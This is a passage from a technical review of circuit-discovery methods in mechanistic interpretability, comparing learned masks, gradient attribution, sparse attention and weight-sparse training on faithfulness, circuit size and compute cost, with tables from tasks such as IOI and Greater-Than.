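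Even a circuit this sparse is hard to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues examined two connected heads in detail. In an expression such as "a and b", the earlier head attends from "and" to "a", and the later head attends from "b" to "and", where it reads what the earlier head wrote. This would let the pair compute the value of the expression, but the researchers did not test that explanation by intervening on the heads.

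Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or 1,120 GPU-hours. A typical GPT-2 Small run took about 45 minutes on one GPU.

### Masking weights as well as edges

An edge between components connects to a whole attention head or MLP, although the task may need only some of the weights inside. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiscoGP, which learns masks over both weights and edges. DiscoGP sets whatever it removes to zero, because Yu and colleagues consider interchange ablation too lenient.

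DiscoGP uses only fully open or fully closed masks during training. It draws a value $s$ between 0 and 1 from a distribution similar to the hard concrete and sets

$$m = \big[\mathbf{1}(s > 0.5) - s\big]_{\text{no gradient}} + s.$$

If $s = 0.7$, then $m = (1 - 0.7) + 0.7 = 1$, so the model runs with the edge fully open. The backward pass ignores the bracketed term and treats the mask as $s$, which has a gradient. This technique, called a straight-through estimator, reduces the risk of damage from rounding, but it computes the gradient from a different formula than the one the model ran. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses the same technique to keep exactly $k$ attention heads open throughout training.

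The training loss also differs from Edge Pruning's. It has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}.$$

The faithfulness term rewards the circuit for giving the full model's answer, and the sparsity term penalises the weights and edges it keeps. The completeness term runs everything outside the circuit and rewards it for giving all the possible answers equal probability. DiscoGP thus includes a knockout test in the search itself. The results for GPT-2 Small were:

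| Task | Weights kept | Edges kept | Accuracy, circuit only | Accuracy, circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 3.08% | 2.98% | 98.0% | 26.0% |
| IOI | 1.79% | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |
| Factual questions | 3.25% | 2.09% | 98.5% | 0.31% |

The circuits pass both tests, although the 26% for agreement is below the 50% expected from guessing. The rest of the model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one when the agreement circuit is removed.

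An ACDC circuit scored only 51.6% on IOI in the same evaluation. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that circuits found by interchange ablation rely on information in the replacement values. They cite an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between clean and corrupted activations on IOI, where 1 means the same direction. But the two prompts differ only in their names, so their activations should be similar, and the small remaining difference could contain everything that identifies the right name. The score may instead be low because the ablation method changed between search and test.

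The choice of loss also affects the circuit. When Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with KL divergence, the circuits averaged 499 edges and 96.95% accuracy. Training only on the task's answer gave 320 edges and 98.65% accuracy. The smaller circuits do the task better, but they aren't trained to match the rest of the model's prediction. For a model that predicts numbers, *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) replaced the KL term with squared error. Its circuits for two neighbouring steps of a recall task had 200 and 40 of the model's 32,936 edges. Each circuit had about five times the full model's error on its own step and did far worse on the other.

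Masking weights also makes it easier to create a circuit that the original model never used. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, applied DiscoGP to speech models and included a control with random weights. On a task with 15 vowels, the test accuracies were:

| Speech model | Pretrained, no masks | Pretrained, with masks | Random weights, with masks |
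|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 79.8% | 89.2% | 77.3% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 55.3% | 85.6% | 74.3% |

Masks alone turned a random network into a fairly good vowel classifier, which outperformed even the unmasked Wav2Vec 2.0. Wei and colleagues cite the gap between random and pretrained networks as evidence that the circuits reflect what the model learned. That is reasonable, but a circuit that beats its own model by 30 points cannot faithfully describe how the model normally behaves. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that training the masks may act like fine-tuning.

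Wei and colleagues also reduced memory use. The number of edge masks grows with the square of both the number of layers and the number of heads per layer. The learned masks closed most links from early layers to the queries and keys of much later heads, so the team let each head's query, key and value read from only two nearby layers. By their formula, this would cut the number of masks for these links in GPT-2 Small from 31,320 to about 11,200. Accuracy often changed little, but for consonants in HuBERT it fell from 79.4% to 71.3%. The restriction also rules out real long-distance links, such as the one from the first MLP to head 10.7 in Chen, Jin and colleagues' three-edge chain.

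### Masking nodes at several scales

Masking nodes instead of edges also saves memory. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) learns masks for whole attention and MLP blocks, for heads and for individual neurons. Masking out a block also masks out everything inside it. The method needs only 55,465 masks for GPT-2 Small, and it doesn't have to keep every component's output separate.

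The masks are again hard concrete and mix clean and corrupted activations. The loss adds a task term to the KL divergence, which penalises the circuit unless it scores the right answer above the wrong one by a set margin. Haider and colleagues compared the resulting circuits with those from Edge Pruning on IOI, Greater-Than and a third task, choosing "he" or "she" after a name:

| Task | Heads removed, node masks | Heads removed, Edge Pruning | KL, node masks | KL, Edge Pruning |
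|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 76.4% | 43.1% | 0.466 | 0.169 |
| Pronouns | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.337 | 0.070 |
| Greater-Than | 93.8% | 75.0% | 0.048 | 0.044 |

Node masks also removed half or more of the MLP blocks and most of the MLP neurons, with task accuracy of at least 95.8%. Edge Pruning removed no MLP neurons because it has no masks for them. The node-mask circuits therefore contain fewer MLP neurons, but on two of the three tasks their predictions are much further from the full model's than those of the Edge Pruning circuits.

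The method used 6.3 GB of memory and took 350 seconds, compared with 33.4 GB and 2,756 seconds for Edge Pruning. The Edge Pruning time matches one that Bhaskar and colleagues had published, so the two methods may not have run on the same hardware. The lower memory use let Haider and colleagues analyse Llama-3.1-8B on a single 40 GB card. They removed 91.0% of the model's heads on IOI but only 28.1% of its MLP blocks.

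The drawback is that the circuit does not show which of the remaining parts communicate. Haider and colleagues suggest masking the edges between those parts afterwards, which increased edge sparsity on IOI by another 3.7 percentage points.

### Starting from gradient scores

EAP is fast but can miss edges that matter only in combination, while Edge Pruning is slower and more accurate. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) runs them in sequence. EAP scores every edge, and a threshold discards only the least important ones. The scores, rescaled to between −1 and 1, then set the starting values of $\log\alpha$ for Edge Pruning.

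They tested this on IOI in GPT-2 Small, with all circuits at about 94% sparsity. They describe accuracy as measured against the hand-found circuit:

| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | not reported | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 s |
| EAP, then Edge Pruning | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 s |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning with nearly the same results. It also kept the four heads that turn the copying heads' attention away from the repeated name, some of which EAP alone had missed at high sparsity.

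The threshold must be generous because a strict filter would discard both edges of the OR gate before mask training, even though one of them is needed. Gu and colleagues have not tuned the threshold, and one task in one small model cannot show how often such losses occur. They acknowledge that results may vary slightly between runs, so the small differences in accuracy and divergence could also be due to chance.

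### Masks over token edges

None of these methods learns a separate mask for each token edge. The closest precedent is GraphMask, from *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020). It learns which messages to keep along the edges of a graph in each layer of a network, much as a token-edge mask would select which connections to keep in attention.

GraphMask trains a small neural network that uses the states at both ends of an edge to predict whether the edge should be kept. It applies this network to every example instead of storing a separate mask value for each edge. The paper compares this with methods that search for a mask on each example separately, using a toy problem where both black and blue edges were relevant. The separate searches kept just one black edge, which was enough to reproduce an answer they had already been given. The shared network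 correctly kept the edges of both colours.

The same approach could suit language models, where a fixed mask for "position 5 reads from position 2" makes sense only if every prompt has the same structure. Haklay and colleagues avoid this problem by using spans, but they select links by gradient scores instead of learning a mask. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) learns to switch token edges on and off, but it does this by retraining the model, so its circuits describe the retrained model rather than the original.

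The number of masks would not be an obstacle for short prompts, since GPT-2 Small has only 17,280 token edges on the 15-token IOI prompt. Nor would the model have to keep component outputs separate. A mask $z_{ij}$ could enter the softmax directly:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} z_{im}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Setting $z_{ij} = 0$ is the same as masking the score. If the attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a mask of 0.5 on the first edge changes them to 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14 after renormalization.

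Darade and Thorat's base-digit models would be convenient for learning masks over edges, because their questions have fixed positions and there are only 550 links to mask if all the heads in a layer share a mask. Training those masks together could show whether the late-layer links kept by their backward search are needed once the early ones are in place.

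## Does training a model for sparse attention give smaller circuits?

Unlike masks, scores and searches, sparse training changes the model's weights. It penalises the model for each token edge it uses until the model uses far fewer. The circuits that researchers then find in the retrained model are smaller, sometimes by a factor of nearly 100, but they may not explain the original model.

Sparse attention does not necessarily make a model easier to interpret. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) found that sparse attention in text classifiers did not single out a small set of influential input words. The states that attention reads from already mix information from many words. Newer methods make attention sparse in every layer, which also limits this mixing.

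### A gate on every token edge

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, Draye, Lei and colleagues fine-tune an existing model after adding a gate to each token edge. The gate is either open or closed, and its chance of being open depends on the match between query and key:

$$g_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \text{head output} = W_O \sum_{j \le i} g_{ij}\,A_{ij}\,v_j.$$

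Here $A_{ij}$ is the ordinary attention weight, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. The model computes the gates for each prompt, so unlike a stored mask over positions, the method doesn't need prompts with a fixed structure.

Suppose a head with 64-dimensional queries and keys can read from three positions:

| Position | $q \cdot k$ | Chance that the gate is open | Attention weight |
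|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 6 | 99.8% | 0.59 |
| "John" | 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| "store" | −6 | 0.2% | 0.13 |

If only the gate for "Mary" opens, the head passes on 0.59 times the value at "Mary". The head drops the other weights without redistributing them, as when a researcher zeroes a weight after the softmax. Subtracting 8 from all three products would leave the attention weights unchanged but lower the chance of an open gate at "Mary" to 12%. Training can therefore close gates without changing how a head ranks the positions.

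A head with nothing to contribute can also close all its gates instead of putting its attention on the first token. In the sparse GPT-2, the share of attention on that token fell to about zero from layer 5 onwards.

Penalising the attention weights would not work as well, because the softmax never makes them exactly zero and small weights can still carry information. Keeping the top $k$ edges for each query, roughly as Stream does with blocks, would give every position the same number of edges.

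### How the penalty adjusts itself

The expected number of open gates in a layer is the sum of their probabilities,

$$\mathbb{E}[N_\ell] = \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j),$$

taken over the layer's heads. Unlike the number of gates that happen to open, this sum has a gradient. For the sampled gates themselves, training uses a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax trick.

The aim is to minimise this number while keeping the language-modelling loss, $\mathrm{CE}$, at or below a target $\tau$:

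$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\theta}\; \Big[\sum_\ell \mathbb{E}[N_\ell] + \lambda\,(\mathrm{CE} - \tau)\Big].$$

Training alternates between updating the model's weights $\theta$ and the multiplier $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1,000, closing one gate is worthwhile as long as it raises the loss by less than 0.001. When the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ falls, and at 500 this limit rises to 0.002. When the loss is above the target, $\lambda$ grows and training gives more weight to prediction again. For example, when OLMo-7B's loss rose suddenly at about 100,000 steps, the pressure towards sparsity eased until the model recovered.

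Draye and colleagues choose an acceptable loss and train the model to be as sparse as possible without exceeding it. Edge Pruning, the mask method from the previous section, instead sets a target sparsity and puts no limit on the loss. Draye and colleagues also add a penalty for diverging from the original model's predictions, which makes training more stable.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
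| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Token edges still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training sequences | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Training time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. A loss increase of 0.02 means the model gives the correct next token about 2% less probability on a typical prediction, and an increase of 0.04 means about 4% less. OLMo also largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks.

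A 64-token sequence has 2,080 permitted pairs of positions, including self-links. If the percentages count only permitted pairs, an average head in the sparse GPT-2 uses fewer than five of them. In OLMo, the average is about 578 out of 131,328, or slightly more than one per position.

The training sequences are much shorter than the models can handle, since OLMo's normal limit is 2,048 tokens. In a preliminary check on longer text, Draye and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B with a limit of 8,192 tokens and kept about 0.4% of its attention edges. On two tests of finding information hidden in a long text, the sparse model scored 0.919 and 0.922, compared with 0.918 and 0.925 for a dense model fine-tuned on the same data. This suggests the sparsity does not depend on short sequences, but they did not look for circuits in this check.

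### How much smaller the circuits are

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues corrupted heads or edges one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the logit difference. They then kept the top $k$, fixed the rest at zero or an average value, and looked for the smallest $k$ that preserved 90% of the logit difference.

On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads and the sparse version needed nine. Those nine heads were also easier to interpret, with each position attending to a single earlier one at a fixed distance. The sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges across variants of IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2, and a longer IOI task and a docstring task in OLMo.

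This is a kept-only test, so it is direct evidence of sufficiency by the 90% measure. For each model, though, the researchers reported whichever replacement, zero or average, gave the smaller circuit. For the main results, they also ranked the heads and edges separately for each prompt, although rankings pooled over a task gave similar results.

Ranking edges by corrupting them one at a time may exaggerate how much sparse training shrinks circuits. Suppose a dense model has 1,000 edges and either of two is enough on its own, so the smallest sufficient circuit has one edge. As with the OR gate, both edges score zero, because corrupting one leaves the other intact. The search might then keep hundreds of other edges before it reaches either. If sparse training removes one of the two, the other becomes essential and ranks first, and the search finds the one-edge circuit.

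GPT-2 Small has backup heads, so this concern applies in practice. Running a learned mask over token edges on both versions of a model would help separate the real reduction from the part that comes from the search. Making circuits easier to find is still useful, and Draye and colleagues present the copying result partly as evidence that sparsity helps simple ranking methods.

### Which heads carry a link between features

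Sparse attention also helps with circuits made of features instead of heads. A feature is a direction in the model's internal states, found by a separately trained network, that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. An attribution graph links features by how strongly one influences another later in the model.

When the two features are at different token positions, attention carries the influence between them. Standard attribution graphs treat attention weights as constants, so they don't explain why the model attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" at the earlier token leads the model to output "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token.

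Their remedy is to divide each link among the heads that carry it, and to split each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the reading position and one at the source. These contributions, called QK attributions, are hard to use if dozens of heads carry the same link, because each head needs its own explanation.

Draye and colleagues trained feature-finding networks on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. They scored each key–query pair (a connection between two tokens in one head) by how much of the strength of a link in a graph is lost when that pair is blocked. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs on average, and 3.4 times fewer heads, to account for 90% of a link. The calculation took minutes per graph instead of hours because a pair with a closed gate always scores zero.

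For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse-attention model accounted for 80% of the link from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. All five attended directly from the final position to the "large" token. Their keys responded to features for "opposite" and "large", both present at that token.

Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with the earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. But when Kamath and colleagues studied a French version of the prompt, the "opposite" features that mattered most were on the query side, at the attending position. Two models can thus use similar features for the same task but combine them differently.

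### Does the retrained model explain the original?

Similar loss does not show that two models compute their answers in the same way. The loss target and the penalty for diverging from the original model constrain only the trained model's predictions, not how it computes them.

In the earlier example with a direct edge *a* and a relay through *b* and *c*, a penalty on edges favours removing the relay and leaving *a* as the only route. The sparse model still outputs "Mary", but its circuit doesn't show that the original also had a relay. Retraining can also create a route that the original never used. GPT-2's retraining ran for 1.2 million steps, or at least 20 billion tokens, which is ample time for a small model's internal structure to be reorganised.

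Draye and colleagues found that the two versions of GPT-2 shared 40% to 50% of their most important heads on IOI and Greater-Than. For individual attention edges on ordinary text, the overlap was only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% between randomly matched heads. They conclude that sparse training reorganises the computation rather than just removing unimportant edges, and regard this as an expected result of the method.

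That is a reasonable goal for someone who wants to use the sparse model itself. A researcher who wants to explain the original model can treat the sparse circuit only as a hypothesis, and a weak one at the level of token edges. The researcher might use the sparse model to choose which heads to examine first, but would still have to test them in the original.

### Making the weights sparse instead

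In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI make the weights sparse instead of the attention patterns. They train small transformers from scratch on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share of weights they keep shrinks during the first half of training, to as little as one in 1,000.

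Circuits in these models have much smaller parts. A node is a single neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes, so the number of edges is not comparable with counts of token edges or component edges.

Gao and colleagues find circuits by learning a mask over nodes after training the model. Each node $i$ has a number $\theta_i$ between −1 and 1, and a step function $H$ turns it into a mask value of 0 or 1:

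$$x_i \;\to\; H(\theta_i)\,x_i + \big(1 - H(\theta_i)\big)\,\bar{x}_i.$$

A node with a mask of 0 always outputs $\bar{x}_i$, its average over the training text. The researchers train the masks to minimize the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. The backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid, much like DiscoGP's straight-through estimator. They then adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. They also rescale the circuit's output, because the masked models are often badly calibrated.

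Hard concrete masks did no better. Keeping the nodes with the highest gradient scores gave much larger circuits than the learned masks, which is another reason to be cautious about circuit sizes obtained by ranking components one by one.

On 20 simple tasks, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar training loss. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects quotation marks, and another detects whether they are single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type.

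Another circuit checks whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete sparse model and dense models of similar ability all made this mistake. This supports the circuit more strongly than its small size does, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a failure they had not used to find the circuit. The shared failure also hints that the dense models have a similar mechanism, although other mechanisms could fail on long lists too.

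The main drawback is that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics cards are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this a "terrible cost". He also sees having to train a new model as a downside, but accepts it to get clean circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists unstable training and difficulty scaling up as the method's main limitations.

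### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained a sparse model together with a set of bridges, which translate between the two models' internal states before every attention layer and MLP. Training rewards three things:

- The translated states should match the other model's actual states.
- The sparse model should reproduce the dense model's predictions when it takes over from a translated dense state partway through.
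- The dense model should do the same when it takes over from a translated sparse state.

These conditions constrain the intermediate steps as well as the final prediction, which sparse post-training does not do.

As a test, the researchers chose a node in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark. They changed its value from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

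Both tests used hand-picked nodes in four-layer models. The results show that a variable found in the sparse model can help control the dense one, but not that the dense model processes that variable through the same circuit.

### When pruning creates the circuit

Even within a weight-sparse model, a small circuit may misrepresent what the model does. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the OpenAI experiments on models trained on children's stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, and results on the third were mixed.

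Drori then used the pruning method to look for a circuit for a meaningless task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found one with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the ordinary task of predicting "he" or "she". The method could therefore assemble a circuit for behaviour that the model did not have.

Drori also found circuits that worked differently from the full model. In one, a head that normally attends to the name spread its attention evenly over all tokens. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that respond to names, so the other tokens contributed almost nothing. A token edge that was prominent in the full model therefore lost its role in the circuit. In other circuits, individual nodes responded to different information after pruning than before.

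The clearest failure was on prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had different genders. A circuit could therefore choose the pronoun by matching the first person's gender, which is correct, or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right on 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule alone. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, and many of those circuits got nearly all the same-gender prompts wrong.

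One cause may be the normalisation step before the output, which rescales the final state to a standard size. A circuit with few nodes produces a small state, so this step amplifies the weak signal that remains. Holding the scaling at its original values gave much larger circuits. It also improved performance on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another.

Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Most of these experiments replaced the removed nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori suspects that averages would give more faithful circuits, but the circuits would also be larger, at around 100 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". The ranking used by Draye and colleagues is less prone to this problem because it doesn't optimise a combination of components to produce the right answer.

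### Sparsity in other places

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested, without relying on a pruned circuit, whether sparse models are easier to understand. They removed single MLP weights and had a language model write a rule describing where each one mattered. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance on new text, and restoring it everywhere else recovered little.

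In OpenAI's weight-sparse model, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights reliably passed. In a pair of story models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, though most nonzero weights still had no reliable description.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead. In their five-layer model, at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at a given position. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons preserved at least 95% of the probability of the model's prediction, and the median was 12. These circuits leave out only MLP neurons and keep attention intact, the reverse of a token-edge circuit.

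A model with more compact circuits is not always sparser overall. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) describes small models that learn to activate only selected neurons and attention units. Their circuits became more localised, but the models became less sparse overall.

An alternative that takes less compute is to find sparse parts in an existing model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two mostly zero matrices. Each column of $A$, paired with the matching row of $B$, forms a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. Researchers can keep or remove these units like any other component.

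GPT-2 Small had a loss of 3.90 after every attention and MLP matrix was replaced with a decomposed version, and further training lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but needed 2.9 billion tokens, compared with 21 million for the decomposed model. On the IOI and docstring tasks, removing the circuits found in the model trained from scratch did almost no damage or even improved performance, whereas the circuits in the decomposed model were necessary. This comparison is weak evidence about OpenAI's sparsest models, because it used a model in which only about 68% of the weights were zero.

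The further training used about 16 million of the 21 million tokens. The circuits therefore again explain a changed model, although the model had less room to reorganise than in sparse post-training, which used billions of tokens. Yan and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing a single MLP matrix, which needs no further training and leaves the rest of the original model unchanged. They did this in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, and the resulting circuits needed fewer active weights than those from the two methods they compared against. However, each circuit covers only one matrix and does not show which token positions the model reads from.

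## Which methods are most accurate, and what do they cost?

Sparse training changes the model's weights, so the circuits it produces explain the changed model rather than the original. Among methods that leave the weights alone, learned masks have given the most faithful small circuits in direct tests, and gradient scores have usually taken the least time. ACDC has been the slowest and has been less faithful than learned masks. All these tests were on component edges. No known test compares a masking search over token edges with ACDC on the same graph.

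The table gives two measures of faithfulness, both for IOI in GPT-2 Small. The KL divergence comes from one timed test in which every circuit left out 96.6% of the component edges. CMD is the benchmark score used earlier for information flow routes. A CMD of 0 is perfect, and about 0.75 means the circuits recover nothing until they include every edge.

| Method | Searches over | Work per search | KL divergence | CMD | Main obstacle in larger models |
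|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking search | Token edges, heads pooled | Up to 840 runs over the validation set (base-digit models) | – | – | Cost grows with the square of prompt length |
| Information flow routes | Token edges and links within streams | One forward pass per prompt | – | 0.42 (adapted to component edges) | Faithfulness |
| ACDC | Component edges | Up to one run over all prompts per edge | 0.92 | – | Time |
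| EAP | Component edges | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair | 3.47 | 0.03 | Faithfulness of small circuits |
| EAP-IG | Component edges | About five backward passes per prompt pair | – | 0.03 | Faithfulness on harder tasks |
| Edge Pruning | Component edges | 3,000 training steps | 0.25 | – | Memory |
| Uniform gradient sampling | Component edges | Mask training | – | 0.03 | Memory |
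| Sparse post-training | Token edges | Seven days of retraining, then a search | – | – | Explains the retrained model |

EAP is the only method with both a divergence score and a CMD score, and the two seem to contradict each other. Its divergence is by far the worst, but its CMD equals that of the best mask method.

### A timed test on IOI

Bhaskar and colleagues ran ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on one H100 graphics card, using IOI prompts from 30 templates. At 96.6% sparsity, each circuit had about 1,100 edges.

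| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 400 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | 0.88 | 40,759 s | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.66 | 43 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.22 | 2,931 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

If the full model were certain of the right name, the divergences for 200 prompts would mean that Edge Pruning's circuit typically gives that name a probability of 78%, ACDC's 40% and EAP's 3%. ACDC and EAP both did worse than choosing at random between the two names, which would give a divergence of 0.69.

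The times for 200 prompts depend on how many prompts each method runs through the model. ACDC tests up to about 32,900 edges on every prompt, which can require 6.6 million runs. Edge Pruning trains for 3,000 steps on 32 prompts at a time, or 96,000 runs in total. EAP processes each of the 200 pairs once.

With 100,000 prompts, Edge Pruning is faster than EAP because its number of training steps is fixed, while the time for EAP and ACDC grows roughly in proportion to the number of prompts. Edge Pruning trains on each prompt 480 times when there are 200 prompts, but on most prompts only once when there are 100,000. At the rate of the smaller runs, ACDC would need about 110 days for 100,000 prompts, and Bhaskar and colleagues omitted that run.

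This reversal is a poor reason to choose Edge Pruning over EAP, because more prompts did not improve EAP's circuits and a researcher would have no reason to give it 100,000. The reversal may also be partly due to the code. At that size, EAP took four times as long as Edge Pruning, even though the two methods process about the same number of prompts and EAP needs no more passes per prompt. Differences in batch size could explain this.

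The difference in faithfulness matters more, but Bhaskar and colleagues were testing their own method, Edge Pruning. They chose some of its settings after pilot runs, and it directly minimizes the divergence that the table reports. ACDC also uses this divergence, but EAP cannot. The gap also depends on the task. On IOI prompts from a single template, and on choosing "he" or "she" after a name, Edge Pruning was only slightly better at high sparsity and about equal at lower sparsity. On IOI prompts from 30 templates, its circuit at 98.8% sparsity was as faithful as ACDC's at 96.8%, which had 2.65 times as many edges.

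Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling also needed about half as many edges as ACDC to reach a similar divergence. They too were testing their own method, but two teams that trained masks in different ways found gains of about the same size.

### Recovering a circuit that people found by hand

EAP looks much better when methods are judged by whether they find the edges that people had already identified. Syed and colleagues reported that its area under the ROC curve, averaged over their tasks, was higher than ACDC's, even though its scores correlated weakly with the true effects of corrupting each edge.

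A method can win on recovery and lose on faithfulness because the ROC curve gives every edge in the reference circuit equal weight. Take an invented graph of 1,000 edges in which ten edges form a chain, and the behaviour fails if any of the ten is missing:

| | Ranks of the ten edges | Area under the curve | Smallest working circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ranking | 1 to 9, and 300 | 0.97 | 300 edges |
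| Second ranking | 91 to 100 | 0.91 | 100 edges |

The first ranking has the better area, but needs three times as many edges before the circuit works. A noisy score can easily produce such a ranking by placing most of the chain above most of the irrelevant edges but ranking one edge that the rest depend on too low. Hanna and colleagues' EAP circuit for IOI, which had nearly all the known components but zero faithfulness, is a real example.

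Recovery scores also don't distinguish between methods that differ greatly in faithfulness. When Bhaskar and colleagues compared the components in their circuits with those in circuits found by hand, Edge Pruning's area under the curve was slightly higher than ACDC's on IOI and slightly lower on Greater-Than. *IBCircuit* (2026), which learns a mask over components, similarly reports a clear win on IOI and a lower score than ACDC on Greater-Than.

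ACDC's circuits were also far more accurate than same-size circuits from EAP-IG, a gradient method, when Bayat Makou and colleagues compared them on a word-copying task. ACDC's extra hours of running time can therefore improve accuracy, at least on that task.

### Five seconds against eight minutes

Ferrando and Voita describe information flow routes as about 100 times faster than patching. Their method took 5 seconds on IOI, which they compared with the 8 minutes Conmy and colleagues had reported for ACDC on 50 prompts.

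The 8-minute figure came from another paper's experiment, and ACDC's running time varies a lot. Bhaskar and colleagues reported 18,783 seconds for 200 prompts. At that rate, 50 prompts would take about 78 minutes, roughly ten times the earlier figure, even on a newer graphics card. The earlier experiment could have been faster because it used a simpler graph or a higher threshold, which removes whole branches sooner.

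ACDC tests each edge by intervening on it, whereas the routes come from an ordinary run and include general-purpose parts that ACDC's contrast leaves out.

EAP is closer in speed to information flow routes. At its rate in the H100 test, it would take about 5 seconds for 50 prompts. Information flow routes have the advantage of needing no corrupted prompts, but they don't seem faster than gradient scores.

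### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A common benchmark removes some of these differences. Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has fixed prompts, fixed corrupted partners and a private test set. Its circuit track covers four kinds of task:

- IOI, with names and objects in the private test set that do not appear in the public data;
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits;
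- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the answer stated in the prompt;
- ARC, a set of school science questions in an easy and a challenge version.

The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. MIB pairs a model with a task only if the model does the task reasonably well, which leaves 11 combinations, counting addition and subtraction as one task.

With $f(C_k)$ as the share of the logit difference recovered by a circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges, MIB has two summary scores:

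$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

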